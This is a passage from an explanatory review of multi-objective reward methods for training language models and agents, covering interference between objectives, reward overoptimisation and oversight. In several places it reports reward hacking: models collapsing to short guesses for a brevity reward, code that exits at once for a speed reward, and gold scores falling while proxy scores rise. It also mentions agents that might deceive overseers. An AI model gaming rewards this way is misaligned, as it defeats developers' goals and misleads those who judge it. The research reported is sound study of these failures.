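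Other methods change how much individual answers count. One of them, GD²PO, leaves out any answer that is above the group's average on one reward and below it on another. Xu and colleagues found that this discards many useful answers. In a tool-use task with two rewards, 23% of the discarded answers matched the correct tool calls exactly. Whether an answer was discarded also depended on the other answers in its group. Increasing the group from 4 answers to 64 reversed the decision for 16% of the answers tested, and for 27% when there were three rewards.

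GPDPO recovers some of this information by comparing answers in pairs. If a discarded answer Pareto-dominates another answer, or another dominates it, training makes the better answer more likely relative to the worse one. This comparison doesn't require weighting the rewards. On a tool-use benchmark, GPDPO did better than GRPO, GDPO and GD²PO with models of 1.7 and 4 billion parameters.

*Beyond Compromise* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that tolerates some conflicts between objectives. It shrinks the penalty when an answer is worse than expected on one objective but much better on the others. With two equally weighted objectives, advantages of +2 and −0.5, and a temperature of 1, the −0.5 becomes about −0.12. This is meant to let the model get worse on one objective temporarily on the way to a better overall result. But a large gain in helpfulness could also shrink the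 penalty for a loss of harmlessness, which a designer who treats safety as a limit would not want.

Tan and colleagues trained Llama models with 1 and 8 billion parameters to be helpful and harmless. For the larger model, a language model acting as judge gave their method an average score of 7.49 out of 10. The best of the three rival multi-objective methods scored 7.03, lower than the 7.13 scored by a model trained on only one of the two rewards.

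### A separate gradient for each reward

*ORPG* (Fang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) calculates a gradient for each reward and then combines the gradients, as PCGrad does for separate tasks. In a plain sum, a longer gradient has more influence, even when both gradients point in similar directions. If one is nine times as long as the other, ORPG compares the plain sum with an alternative in which the ratio is three to one, the square root of nine. It then chooses a direction between the two, which is closer to the alternative when the gradients agree more.

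If the objectives' gradients conflict, ORPG removes the conflicting parts. When one objective has priority, as correctness does over length, ORPG changes only the other objective's gradient.

The researchers trained Qwen3-4B to be helpful and harmless and tested what each part of the method contributed. The scores are averages over three sets of prompts.

| Method | Helpful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
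| GRPO | 5.11 | 6.41 |
| GDPO | 5.17 | 6.44 |
| Separate gradients, simply added | 5.19 | 6.70 |
| With conflict removal only | 5.21 | 6.71 |
| With rebalancing only | 5.56 | 6.86 |
| Full ORPG | 5.59 | 6.90 |

Nearly all of the gain in helpfulness came from rebalancing gradients that already agreed. The versions without rebalancing had no gradient conflicts. ORPG's update at each step is a weighted sum of the two gradients, so the method is another way of adjusting those weights during training. Learned reward models supplied both the training signal and the test scores, so some of the improvement may reflect those models' biases.

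In mathematics, ORPG raised average accuracy by 1.1 percentage points to 66.7% and shortened answers by 19%. GRPO, GDPO and GD²PO shortened answers by about half, but their accuracy fell to between 59% and 61%. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of separate gradients, because ORPG also applied its length signal only among correct answers, which had helped GDPO on AIME, while the other methods used the simpler length reward.

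### A separate policy for each reward

Another option is to train a model for each reward and merge the models afterwards, as Rewarded Soups does by averaging their parameters. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (Liang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) proposes PRISM, a different kind of mixture that also operates during training. It has one policy for each reward and one "negative" policy that learns to produce failures of any kind. The policies share a single network, and a short learned prefix determines which policy the network acts as.

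To choose the next token, PRISM combines the scores that the policies give each candidate:

$$z=\sum_k \alpha_k z_k^{+}-\gamma z^{-}$$

Here $z_k^{+}$ is the score from the policy for reward $k$, $z^{-}$ is the score from the negative policy, and the weights satisfy $\sum_k\alpha_k-\gamma=1$. Suppose the weights are 0.6 for correctness, 0.6 for format and 0.2 for the negative policy. One token scores 2 for correctness and 1 for format, and another scores 1.5 for each, so the weighted sum of these two scores is 1.8 for both tokens. If the negative policy gives the first token 3 and the second 0, their final scores are 1.2 and 1.8, and the model is more likely to choose the second. A user can change the weights without retraining, but computation and memory use grow with the number of policies.

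On science questions, Liang and colleagues report gains of 17.8, 8.0 and 0.6 points over the best rival for three models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. The 8.0-point gain appears to contain an arithmetic error. It relies on an average of 58.45 for one benchmark, but the three scores being averaged are 87.95, 29.24 and 25.67, which gives 47.62. With that correction, the gain is about 2.6 points.

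PRISM's largest gain came mostly from format. On the harder of the two benchmarks, 81% of its answers had the right format, compared with 28% for the best competing method, while accuracy was 33.0% compared with 30.8%. On tool use, PRISM scored 53.5% on one measure of accuracy, compared with 52.1% for GDPO, and the two roughly tied on another. Replacing the separate policies with a single positive one lowered PRISM's score on the first measure to 52.6%, so separating them contributed little to accuracy in that task.

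### When the raters disagree

A preference score can hide several objectives in one number before anyone adds rewards together. Reward models usually learn from comparisons, using a formula that converts a difference in total reward into a probability of being preferred:

$$P(A\succ B)=\frac{e^{R(A)}}{e^{R(A)}+e^{R(B)}}$$

If one rater always prefers fast movement and another always prefers slow movement, the pooled data contain equal numbers of votes for each. The formula then fits best when $R(A)=R(B)$, so the reward model learns that speed doesn't matter, although both raters think it does.

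Adikari, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *LEMUR*, avoid this by learning a separate reward model for each rater, or "teacher". They then train six policies that weight the teachers differently. They tested the method on simulated robots and a moon lander, not on language models, and most of the teachers were computer programs with known preferences. Policies trained on pooled feedback made little progress, while LEMUR performed almost as well as an agent with access to the teachers' true rewards.

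That comparison favours LEMUR, because each teacher's score came from the best available policy, and the pooled method had only one, which can't be both fast and slow. Against another method with six policies, LEMUR covered about 60% more of the space of outcomes on Hopper, the one-legged robot, but the two were similar on the other three tasks. In a small test, two of the researchers made 200 comparisons each, and LEMUR found a policy between their preferences.

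Learning separate rewards keeps a disagreement visible, but someone still has to choose one of the six policies or give each teacher a different one.

### One model with adjustable priorities

He, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *One Model for All*, train a single language model that takes a list of priorities at the start of each prompt, such as 0.7 for humour and 0.3 for helpfulness. Their training method, MOC, uses many such lists. It rewards the model for a high weighted sum of rewards and penalises it when its average rewards are too far from the listed numbers. An automatic rule sets the balance between these two aims at each step.

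Because the penalty treats priorities as targets, the scale of the rewards matters. If the target for helpfulness is 0.3 and the reward model gives the answers an average score of 2, the penalty pushes helpfulness down. He and colleagues accept this because they aim to follow the user's priorities, not to maximize every score.

They trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on one graphics processor and measured the area covered by its range of outcomes. A larger area means better or more varied trade-offs.

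| Method | Humour and helpfulness | Harmlessness and helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| MOC | 14.2 | 10.2 |
| Rewards written into the prompt, no reinforcement learning | 6.7 | 9.3 |
| Separate models, each with a fixed weighted sum | 6.8 | 9.0 |
| Rewarded Soups | 6.1 | 8.9 |

MOC's advantage was large for one pair of objectives and modest for the other. The weighted-sum baseline had only 5 settings, while the other methods had 11, and additional settings can only increase the area covered. This can't explain the whole advantage, because two methods with 11 settings did no better than the weighted sums on humour and helpfulness. MOC and the weighted sums both scored perfectly on following the order of the user's priorities. MOC's practical advantage is that it needs one model, while the weighted sums need five. It also followed priorities it had not seen in training, though these lay between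 ones it had seen.

### Would better weights do the same?

Several of these methods change the effective weights on the rewards, so a fair comparison would test them against a plain weighted sum with well-chosen weights. In multi-task learning, such sums often performed as well as more complicated methods.

Liu and colleagues tested this on one 7-billion-parameter model, keeping the weight on correctness at 1 and trying four weights for length. Lowering the length weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 barely changed how many answers went over the limit, and only a weight of 0.25 made a clear difference, because keeping answers short is much easier to learn than solving the problems. The weights had a steadier effect when only correct answers could earn the length reward. GDPO achieved a better trade-off between correctness and length than GRPO throughout, which suggests that its advantage in mathematics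 was not just the result of a badly chosen length weight.

The main tool-use comparison gave both rewards equal weight although one had six times the range of the other, so it doesn't show how GRPO would do with a larger weight on format. The main comparisons for ORPG and GPDPO don't include a sum with tuned weights either. The language models in all these experiments had between 1 and 8 billion parameters, and most were trained on two or three rewards. The results may not carry over to much larger models or to rubrics with dozens of criteria.

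Even if the right fixed weights would work as well as weights adjusted during training, finding them takes repeated runs. Fang and colleagues' standard maths run took about 22 hours on eight H200 processors. Trying four weights for length would take about 88 hours, and trying every combination of four values for two relative weights would take about 350 hours. A method that adjusts the weights during training could save most of that time.

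## Can the result of training on several objectives be predicted?

A short formula gives the change in every objective for one small training step. A whole run is much harder to predict, because training changes the quantities in the formula. A reward that works well at first can also become a poor guide to what its designers want.

### The covariance rule

A language model gives each possible answer $y$ a probability $p(y)$, and training on a score $s(y)$ makes high-scoring answers more likely. In an idealised update with step size $\eta$, the new probabilities are

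$$p'(y)\propto p(y)\,e^{\eta s(y)}$$

A small step multiplies each probability by about $1+\eta(s(y)-\bar s)$, where $\bar s$ is the average score. The average of any objective $r_m$ then changes by

$$\Delta \bar r_m\approx\eta\sum_y p(y)\,r_m(y)\,\big(s(y)-\bar s\big)=\eta\,\mathrm{Cov}(r_m,s)$$

Covariance measures whether two quantities rise and fall together. An objective improves if the answers that do well on it also tend to have high scores overall, and gets worse if they tend to have low ones. Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, call this the local covariance law. If the score is a weighted sum of the objectives, the rule becomes

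$$\Delta \bar r_m\approx\eta\sum_j w_j\,\mathrm{Cov}(r_m,r_j)$$

Take a model whose answers vary in accuracy and brevity. Each has a variance of 1, and their covariance is −0.6 because short answers are more often wrong. The designer gives accuracy a weight of 1 and brevity a weight of 0.5. Leaving out the step size, the changes are

$$\text{accuracy: } 1\times1+0.5\times(-0.6)=0.7$$
$$\text{brevity: } 1\times(-0.6)+0.5\times1=-0.1$$

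Brevity gets worse even though the model is rewarded for it. The total score still rises, by $0.7-0.05=0.65$, so a designer who watches only the total won't notice the decline. Brevity improves only if its weight is above 0.6.

The rule also explains why easy objectives tend to improve first. A pass/fail reward with success rate $p$ has variance $p(1-p)$, which is tiny when the model nearly always fails. If a model solves 1% of its problems and is brief half the time, independently of whether it solves them, then with equal weights brevity improves about 25 times as fast as accuracy.

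### The same rule in biology

Biologists use an almost identical formula for natural selection. If $f$ is an individual's number of offspring divided by the average number, and $z$ is a trait such as height, the average trait changes by

$$\Delta\bar z=\mathrm{Cov}(f,z)+\mathbb{E}(f\,\Delta z)$$

This is the Price equation. The covariance is the effect of selection, and the other term covers differences between parents and their offspring. *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (Frank, 2025) shows that many learning algorithms fit an extended version of it. Frank stresses that the equation divides up change and is not a hypothesis about the world, so it makes a forecast only if someone can estimate its terms in advance.

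The five delivery robots illustrate the selection term. Selecting on a weighted sum of 0.7 for speed and 0.3 for safety kept A, B and E, which raised average speed from 5.8 to 7.7 and lowered average safety from 4.6 to 3.0. In an evolutionary search such as AlphaEvolve, a language model then rewrites the survivors, and the covariance among the parents cannot be used to predict the effects of that rewriting.

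Lande's equation applies the selection term to several traits at once:

$$\Delta\bar{\mathbf z}=\mathbf G\boldsymbol\beta$$

The matrix $\mathbf G$ holds the genetic variances and covariances of the traits. The vector $\boldsymbol\beta$ gives the direct effect of each trait on relative fitness, with the others held fixed. With the numbers from the accuracy and brevity example, the equation reads

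$$\begin{pmatrix}1&-0.6\\-0.6&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1\\0.5\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0.7\\-0.1\end{pmatrix}$$

So $\boldsymbol\beta$ corresponds to the weights in a reward, and $\mathbf G$ to the covariances between objectives. $\mathbf G$ includes only genetic variation because offspring don't inherit the rest.

In *Floral signals evolve in a predictable way under artificial and pollinator selection*, Zu, Schiestl and colleagues (2020) tested the equation on 16 traits of fast-growing *Brassica rapa* plants: height, three measures of flower size and 12 scent compounds. In one experiment, they bred from the tallest plants in some lines and the shortest in others. Height and most of the scent compounds changed in the predicted direction, though height changed by less than predicted. Flower size did not change as predicted, and flowers in the short lines got larger when the equation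 predicted they would get smaller.

In another experiment, bumblebees pollinated the plants for nine generations. The changes in nine of the 12 scents fell within the predictions' margins of error, but only seven of those nine predictions differed clearly from zero. Three of these seven scents increased even though direct selection acted against them, because they shared genes with traits that selection favoured. With hoverflies as pollinators, only one scent's prediction was both accurate and clearly different from zero. Zu and colleagues estimated $\boldsymbol\beta$ from the same experiments, so even the accurate predictions relied partly on data from the experiments they were predicting.

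### Interference between objectives in language models

Lu and Jiang looked for objectives that get worse during training in nine language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. Their main tests used MATH-500, a set of competition maths problems, with three rewards of 0 or 1:

- Accuracy: the final answer is right.
- Clarity: the response shows its steps and marks its final answer.
- Conciseness: the response is shorter than the average of the model's responses so far.

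The study compared nine existing ways of combining these rewards, including a plain sum and several methods that adjust the weights or gradients during training. An objective counted as suffering interference if it fell from its peak while another objective improved, and if the drop was both more than 15% of its range and more than random noise would explain.

This happened in 19 of 30 training runs, which tested the nine methods and one of Lu and Jiang's own on three small models. The objective that suffered was always accuracy. When GRPO replaced a simpler algorithm, it happened in 21 of 30 runs.

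Unstable training could also make accuracy fall, so one model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base, was also trained on accuracy alone. It finished at 53.5%, 6 points below its peak. With all three rewards, it finished at 35.9%, 14 points below its peak, and its responses were less than a quarter as long. Most of the decline therefore came from combining the objectives.

Methods such as PCGrad correct gradients that point in opposing directions. They would have had little to correct here, because the gradients for the three rewards were mostly either slightly aligned or unrelated.

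The choice of model mattered more than the method. Of the 19 runs with interference, 18 were on two Qwen2.5 models. On Qwen3-1.7B-Base, only the plain sum caused interference. Among the larger models, accuracy fell from 67% to 51% on Qwen2.5-7B-Base but rose from 31% to 80% on Qwen3-8B-Base with the same rewards and method. Lu and Jiang offer a mathematical explanation based on how easily each model can move towards the best answers, but some of its quantities take too much computation to calculate for modern language models, so developers can't yet use it to predict which models will have the problem.

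### How well does the covariance rule predict the decline?

The rule worked in a test of instruction-following. One reward was for obeying the instructions, and another, which Lu and Jiang called helpfulness, was for writing up to 150 words. The helpfulness reward had by far the smallest covariance with the total score, and the covariance was negative for 42% of prompts. By the end of training, the helpfulness reward had fallen by 0.04, while the obedience reward had risen by 0.19.

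The rule failed on a programming task. The share of programs that passed their tests fell from 56.5% to 42.4% as the programs shrank from 73 tokens to 19, even though the covariance between passing and the total score was almost never negative. Lu and Jiang attribute such failures to the rule covering only a single step. That can't be the whole explanation, because a run is a series of steps, and an objective whose covariance stayed positive would keep rising if every step followed the rule.

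Real updates must differ from the ideal one in some important way. They change parameters that all answers share, so training on one problem affects the answers to others. In the simplified model in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026), ordinary gradient ascent also multiplies the change in each behaviour's log-probability score by how common the behaviour already is. Rare behaviours therefore respond more slowly than the covariance rule predicts.

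Lu and Jiang's own method, COVER, uses the covariance as a warning signal. It keeps a running average of each objective's covariance with the training update and raises that objective's weight whenever the average is below a target. It never lowers a weight directly. The results for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base on MATH-500 depend on the target:

| Target for accuracy | Final share of weight on accuracy | Final accuracy | Fall from peak | Conciseness |
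|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain sum) | 33% | 35.8% | 14.9 points | 0.96 |
| 0.15 | 38% | 35.1% | 16.5 points | 0.98 |
| 0.20 | 46% | 38.9% | 12.8 points | 0.95 |
| 0.40 | 74% | 43.5% | 10.1 points | 0.86 |

The highest target recovered a little under half of the accuracy lost by adding the other two rewards, but reduced conciseness somewhat. The covariance never reached targets of 0.20 or above, so COVER raised the weight on accuracy at every step. A simple schedule that increased this weight over time might have done as well.

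COVER also reduced the decline on the programming task, from 14.1 points to 9.0. But it didn't prevent a collapse on a summarisation task, where summaries shrank to about four tokens. Coverage of the reference summary had fallen by nearly half within ten steps, before COVER could shift much weight towards that objective.

### Why the covariances change

Training changes which answers a model gives, which can change the covariances. Once a model scores almost perfectly on an objective, those scores vary little, so that objective's own weight has less effect. Zu and colleagues found a similar change in their plants. After selection for height, the genetic variance in height was about 2.8 cm² in the tall line, compared with 23 cm² in the unselected plants, so the same selection pressure would have about an eighth of the direct effect in the tall line.

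A covariance can also change sign. Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, study a model that can pursue either a hard main objective or an easy extra one. In a simplified version, the model can write a full solution, which is correct 90% of the time but never brief, or a short guess, which is always brief and never correct. It can also write something useless. A correct answer and a brief one each earn 1 point. Applying the idealised update with a step size of 0.1 gives these results:

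| Steps | Useless | Short guess | Full solution | Accuracy | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5% | 45% | 41% | 0.46 |
| 50 | 1% | 15% | 84% | 75% | 0.91 |
| 200 | 0% | 45% | 55% | 49% | 0.95 |
| 500 | 0% | 94% | 6% | 5% | 0.99 |

At first, half of the answers are useless, so full solutions score well above average. Once the useless answers have gone, most answers are either full solutions, which score 0.9 points on average, or guesses, which score 1. Accuracy then falls while the average score keeps rising. A developer who extrapolated from the first 50 steps would wrongly predict that accuracy would keep rising.

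Li and colleagues prove that if an easy reward is more reliable than a hard one, the model ends up pursuing the easy one, even if it starts out mostly pursuing the hard one. This holds under any rule that treats the two rewards alike and gives credit for earning just one of them. Their proof covers an idealised form of GRPO with three possible actions, but they saw the same pattern when training real models. Some models shrank their solutions to a bare guess to earn a reward for brevity, and others wrote programs that exited at once to earn a reward for speed. Normalising each reward separately, the idea behind GDPO, did not prevent this.

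In the simplified example, a weight below 0.9 on brevity would protect full solutions. But on problems the model solves only half the time, the weight would have to be below 0.5. This may partly explain why, in Li and colleagues' experiments, a weight that was safe for one model size failed for another. Lowering the weight delayed the collapse but didn't prevent it.

Their remedy is to give the extra reward only when the model achieves the main objective, as Liu and colleagues did with length. To decide which reward comes first, they train briefly on each one alone and choose the one that changes the model least, because they expect a reward with easy shortcuts to change it more. This method led them to choose correctness in every setting they tested. When the extra reward was for brevity, Qwen3-4B trained this way solved 58.1% of problems within four tries, compared with 22.0% when trained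 on a plain sum of the two rewards. Its responses were 44% shorter than after training on correctness alone.

### When a proxy stops tracking the goal

The rewards in these examples measured what they were supposed to measure, but many rewards are only proxies. An optimiser tends to find answers that score well on the proxy but less well on the real goal. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, were the first to measure this effect in detail. Because human ratings are expensive, they used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judgement. They trained smaller proxy models on its preferences, optimised language models against the proxies, and recorded how the gold score changed.

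The gold score rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. Gao and colleagues measured optimisation by the KL divergence, which is larger the more the optimised model's answers differ from the original's. With $d$ for its square root, the gold score followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}=d(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

The formula on the left is for generating $n$ answers and keeping the one with the highest proxy score. The one on the right is for reinforcement learning. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the set-up. With invented values of $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.25$, choosing the best of $n$ answers gives

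| Answers to choose from | $d$ | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 150 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

Gao and colleagues chose their best-of-$n$ formula using data for up to 1,000 answers and then tested it on up to 60,000. It predicted the results well, which is much stronger evidence than fitting a curve afterwards. The formula's constants also changed smoothly with the size of the proxy model, so the researchers could predict the peak gold score for other sizes. Larger language models gained less from optimisation but reached their peak at almost the same divergence.

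Later work extended these results beyond the GPT-3 models that Gao and colleagues used. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. A quadratic curve in $d$ fitted about as well, so the rise and fall is better established than the exact formula.

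Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much extra preference data helps. In their theory, the best achievable gain is roughly proportional to

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\,K)}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and $K$ is the limit on KL divergence. More optimisation helps only up to a point set by the data. They tested the effect of data with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, and the square root of $\log M$ fitted the peak gold score closely, though for the smallest proxy models $\log M$ fitted about as well. If the gain were exactly proportional to this square root, 500 times as much data would raise it by only 40%. The experiments selected or reweighted existing answers, so they don't show whether the same law holds when a model is trained by reinforcement learning.

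Even when a reward is split into many criteria, a model's gold score can fall while its proxy score rises. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the gold score of a model trained on medical rubrics peaked at 31.2% on a separate set of health questions after about 240 steps, then declined while its proxy score climbed to 72%. On science questions, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak.

### Objectives left out of the reward

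A reward can also fail because it omits something. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) study an agent that divides limited resources among several things people value, with a reward that covers only some of them. They prove that if optimisation settles at a final state, everything the reward leaves out ends up at its minimum. For example, a delivery robot might have a fixed amount of engineering effort to divide among speed, safety and quietness. If the reward covers only speed and safety, moving effort from quietness to either of them could raise the reward, so quietness ends up with none.

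This theorem applies at the end of optimisation, when the objectives compete for the same resources. Over a shorter period, the covariance rule allows an omitted objective to improve if it tends to accompany a rewarded one. When Lu and Jiang rewarded only accuracy, clarity rose from 3% to 89%, because working through a problem in steps helps a model solve it. But an early improvement in an omitted objective may not last. When they rewarded only clarity, accuracy rose from 2% to a peak of about 48% and then fell to 13%.

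### Forecasting from a few training runs

Since theory alone can't predict a long run, developers can try several sets of weights and look at the results. Lu and Jiang did this on a small scale for their instruction-following task:

| Weights (helpfulness, obedience, conciseness) | Helpfulness | Obedience | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33, 0.34, 0.33 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.90 |
| 0.34, 0.35, 0.31 | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.86 |
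| 0.45, 0.30, 0.25 | 0.95 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| 0.55, 0.25, 0.20 | 0.99 | 0.61 | 0.96 |

As the weights shifted towards helpfulness, helpfulness and obedience moved in the expected directions, but conciseness ended highest when its weight was lowest, which few designers would have predicted from the weights. One possible reason is that the score compares each response with the model's own earlier average, so a response of about 150 words can count as both helpful and concise if earlier ones were longer.

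Running such a sweep on a small model takes less compute, but the results may not hold for a larger one. COVER worked best with a target of 0.40 on a 1.5-billion-parameter model. On a 7-billion-parameter model from the same family, only a target of 0.10 reliably reduced the decline and kept final accuracy above that of the plain sum. Gao and colleagues' smooth curves show that forecasting across model sizes can work, but the curves come from varying the size of the reward model within one family and one task.

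Another way to save on training is to interpolate between finished models, as in Rewarded Soups, which Alexandre Ramé and colleagues introduced in 2023. For two copies of a model, each trained on a different reward, the mixture is

$$\theta_\lambda=(1-\lambda)\,\theta_A+\lambda\,\theta_B$$

A developer can then test any value of $\lambda$ without more training. For a single small gradient step, the mixture is exact because the gradient of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the gradients. Over longer runs it is an approximation, because each model's later steps depend on its earlier ones. In He and colleagues' comparison, Rewarded Soups covered nearly as much of the space of outcomes as separately trained models, though it had the advantage of more settings. Mixing is therefore a reasonable way to preview a trade-off before a full run.

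### A small set of policies with a guarantee

A developer may not need to predict the effect of every weighting if a few policies can cover them all. In the simplified Hopper example, Sprint, Creep and Stand were each best over a range of weights, so those three policies were enough for anyone with a linear preference. Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2026), in *Many Preferences, Few Policies*, extend this idea to language models. They look for a portfolio $P$ of policies such that, for every set of weights $w$, at least one policy $\pi$ in the portfolio satisfies

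$$J_w(\pi)\ge(1-\varepsilon)\,J_w^*-\delta$$

Here $J_w(\pi)$ is the policy's weighted score, minus any penalty for moving away from the original model, and $J_w^*$ is the best achievable value. The tolerances $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ set how far below this best value a policy may fall.

The PALM method starts with a grid of possible weights for the objectives. It trains a policy for one set of weights, works out which others that policy already serves well enough, and trains another policy only if some are not yet covered. Finally, it removes policies that the others make unnecessary. In experiments, its sets of policies generally came closer to the best scores than sets of the same size trained with evenly spaced or random weights.

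Kim and colleagues also prove a limit on the portfolio's size. For $d$ rewards, it contains at most

$$d\left(2+\frac{6}{\mu}\log\frac{1}{\alpha}\right)^{d-1}$$

policies, where smaller values of $\mu$ and $\alpha$ mean tighter tolerances. With $\mu=0.05$ and $\alpha=0.01$, which allow a proportional error of up to 10% and a further fixed error, the limit is about 1,100 policies for two rewards and 920,000 for three. Real portfolios can be far smaller, but the proof alone doesn't promise a practical number.

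The guarantee also applies only to the weighted score. In the example with short guesses, the policy with the highest total almost always answered wrongly, and a portfolio could include it as the right choice for someone who weighted the two rewards equally. People would have to read the answers to notice, which is easier with a few policies than with hundreds.

### Behaviour outside the training prompts

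Developers also want to shape a model's character, meaning how it behaves in situations outside its training. The covariance rule helps little with this because it describes changes on the training prompts.

Suppose a developer trains a model to admit its mistakes when it writes programs, and then tests it on more programming tasks. A high score wouldn't show whether the model also admits mistakes when it gives medical advice, so the developer could overestimate how much its behaviour had changed outside programming.

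The medical experiment in *Rubric Dropout*, which measured the quality of answers rather than character, shows how far results can differ between training questions and unfamiliar ones. Between steps 400 and 600, the model's reward averaged 98% on its training questions. On separate health questions, its proxy score averaged just under 70% and its gold score 28%. The separate questions may have been harder, but the gap could not be detected from the training reward alone.

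## Are agents trained on several objectives safer or easier to correct?

Developers can't reliably predict the result of a long training run, so they need ways to notice a bad result and correct it. Supporters of vector rewards argue that separate objectives make agents easier to correct and extreme behaviour less likely. The argument about correction is sound, but only for concerns that someone has thought to measure. Extreme behaviour seems to depend less on the number of objectives than on how training combines them.

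### The danger of maximising one quantity

*Scalar reward is not enough* compares the pebble-collecting agent to the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment in which a superintelligent agent with the goal of making as many paperclips as possible enslaves humanity and uses up every available resource. Vamplew and his co-authors also describe a more ordinary example of harm, in which software trades a household's home-generated electricity. If the software's reward covers only the household's comfort and costs, the best strategy may include bluff bids and market manipulation.

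Adding objectives alone doesn't remove this danger. An agent rewarded for collecting as many pebbles and shells as possible is no safer than one rewarded only for pebbles. A single reward can also have a stopping point, like the reward for the simulated animal that had to keep two nutrients near their set points. The thought experiment is therefore a reason to include safety and upper limits in the reward, and a designer can often do this with a single scalar reward.

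A better argument for a list of objectives is that people rarely specify the right goals on the first try. Vamplew and his co-authors point out that philosophers disagree about ethics, that moral values differ between cultures and political parties, and that priorities change. A self-driving car's engineers are unlikely to be ethicists or legal experts, and they may not be responsible for the car once it is on the road. The people who are responsible need to see how it trades travel time against energy use and the risk of injury.

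### Asking when the trade-off is unclear

Suppose a parrot gets loose in an automated factory. The control system recognises an animal, but it has never had to weigh an animal's safety against production. Vamplew and his co-authors propose that the system ask a responsible person what to do, or shut down safely if it can't reach one. If the parrot flies into the production line, there may be no time for either, so the system has to act at once and report its decision for later review.

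Separate estimates for each objective can help an agent decide when to ask. Suppose, with invented figures, that stopping a production line saves a parrot worth $w$ points but loses 2 points of production. The agent knows only that $w$ is between 0.5 and 4. Stopping is right if $w$ is above 2, but the agent can't tell whether it is, so it should ask. If stopping lost only 0.2 points, it would be right for every plausible $w$, and the agent could stop the line without asking. An agent trained on a total with $w$ fixed at 1 would keep the line running when stopping loses 2 points, with no sign that its decision depended on a guess.

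An agent with a single reward could also defer if it learned several plausible reward functions and asked for guidance whenever they conflicted. Either way, the agent has to recognise when it is uncertain, which is hardest in situations unlike its training. Vamplew and his co-authors don't test this proposal.

### The review-and-adjust cycle

They also propose a cycle for correcting agents after deployment:

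1. The agent learns a set of policies that covers the best choice for every utility function its users might have.
2. It selects the policy that best fits the current utility function.
3. It carries out that policy.
4. An overseer reviews the outcome and the agent's explanation of its choice, either after an incident or at a regular inspection.
5. The overseer or the agent makes a change that depends on what went wrong.

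The five delivery robots can illustrate the last step. Suppose the owner has chosen B, which scored 6 for speed and 6 for safety.

| What the review finds | Example | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| The trade-off is wrong | B is as safe as predicted, but residents want a safer robot | The owner switches to C, with no retraining |
| The estimates are wrong or very uncertain | B is much less safe on icy pavements | The agent gets more training |
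| An objective is missing | B wakes people at night | Developers add quietness to the model and retrain |

The cycle saves the most work when only the trade-off between the objectives is wrong, but a vector reward is little better than a scalar one if an objective is missing.

The overseer can be a person, another AI or the agent itself. An agent that reviews its own decisions may repeat the error that caused the problem. Vamplew and his co-authors also acknowledge that a superintelligent agent might deceive its overseers or reason in ways that people can't follow. They still prefer imperfect oversight to none and expect separate objectives to make it more transparent. They give no experimental evidence that people who can see separate scores catch more mistakes.

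### Targets with an upper limit

Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025), in *BioBlue*, distinguish two ways to discourage extremes. One is a bounded objective, such as body temperature, which has a target range. Going above that range harms what the agent is trying to protect. The other is an objective, such as savings, that has no upper limit but brings diminishing returns.

Suppose an agent has 1,000 units to divide between objectives A and B, which both start at 100, and a unit of A is worth 10% more. To maximise a plain sum, it gives everything to A. With diminishing returns, its utility might instead be

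$$U=1.1\ln T_A+\ln T_B$$

where $T_A$ and $T_B$ are the totals. Another unit is now worth about $1.1/T_A$ if it goes to A and $1/T_B$ if it goes to B. The best division makes these equal, which leaves about 629 units in A and 571 in B. The soft worst-case functions tested in grid worlds use the same idea.

Diminishing returns discourage an agent from neglecting any one objective, but they never give it a reason to stop, since a logarithm has no maximum. A bounded target gives it one, although the agent might still go to extremes to stay on target. In a discussion of his essay *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment*, Pihlakas considers an agent that has to produce 100 paperclips and creates a second agent that keeps building walls to protect them. He accepts that something like this could happen and regards bounded goals as necessary for safety but not sufficient.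 He adds that building walls uses resources, so an agent with several objectives should eventually switch to something else. But anything the agent's objectives leave out could still be harmed.

### Language models with several goals

Pihlakas and Kuriakose tested whether two language models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, can balance such goals when they have clear information about each one. At each step, the model saw the rules, the full history and a separate reward for each objective, and replied with one or two numbers. Each model had 10 runs of 100 steps.

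| Task | Goal | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Renewable resource | Harvest steadily without depleting the stock | GPT-4o mini often took too little, Claude too much |
| One bounded variable | Keep it near a target | Mostly successful |
| Two bounded variables | Keep both near their targets | Both models sometimes pushed one far above its target |
| Two totals with diminishing returns | Divide up to 10 units per step evenly | Both models often put everything into one |

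In the bounded tasks, the model earned 1 point for each unit it added to a variable. If the variable was more than 10 units from its target, the model lost 10 points for each unit of distance. In one run, GPT-4o mini kept increasing the amount it added to the second variable. At step 99 it added 325 units, which left the variable 10,984 above its target of 100. It gained 325 points for the addition and lost about 110,000 for the distance from the target.

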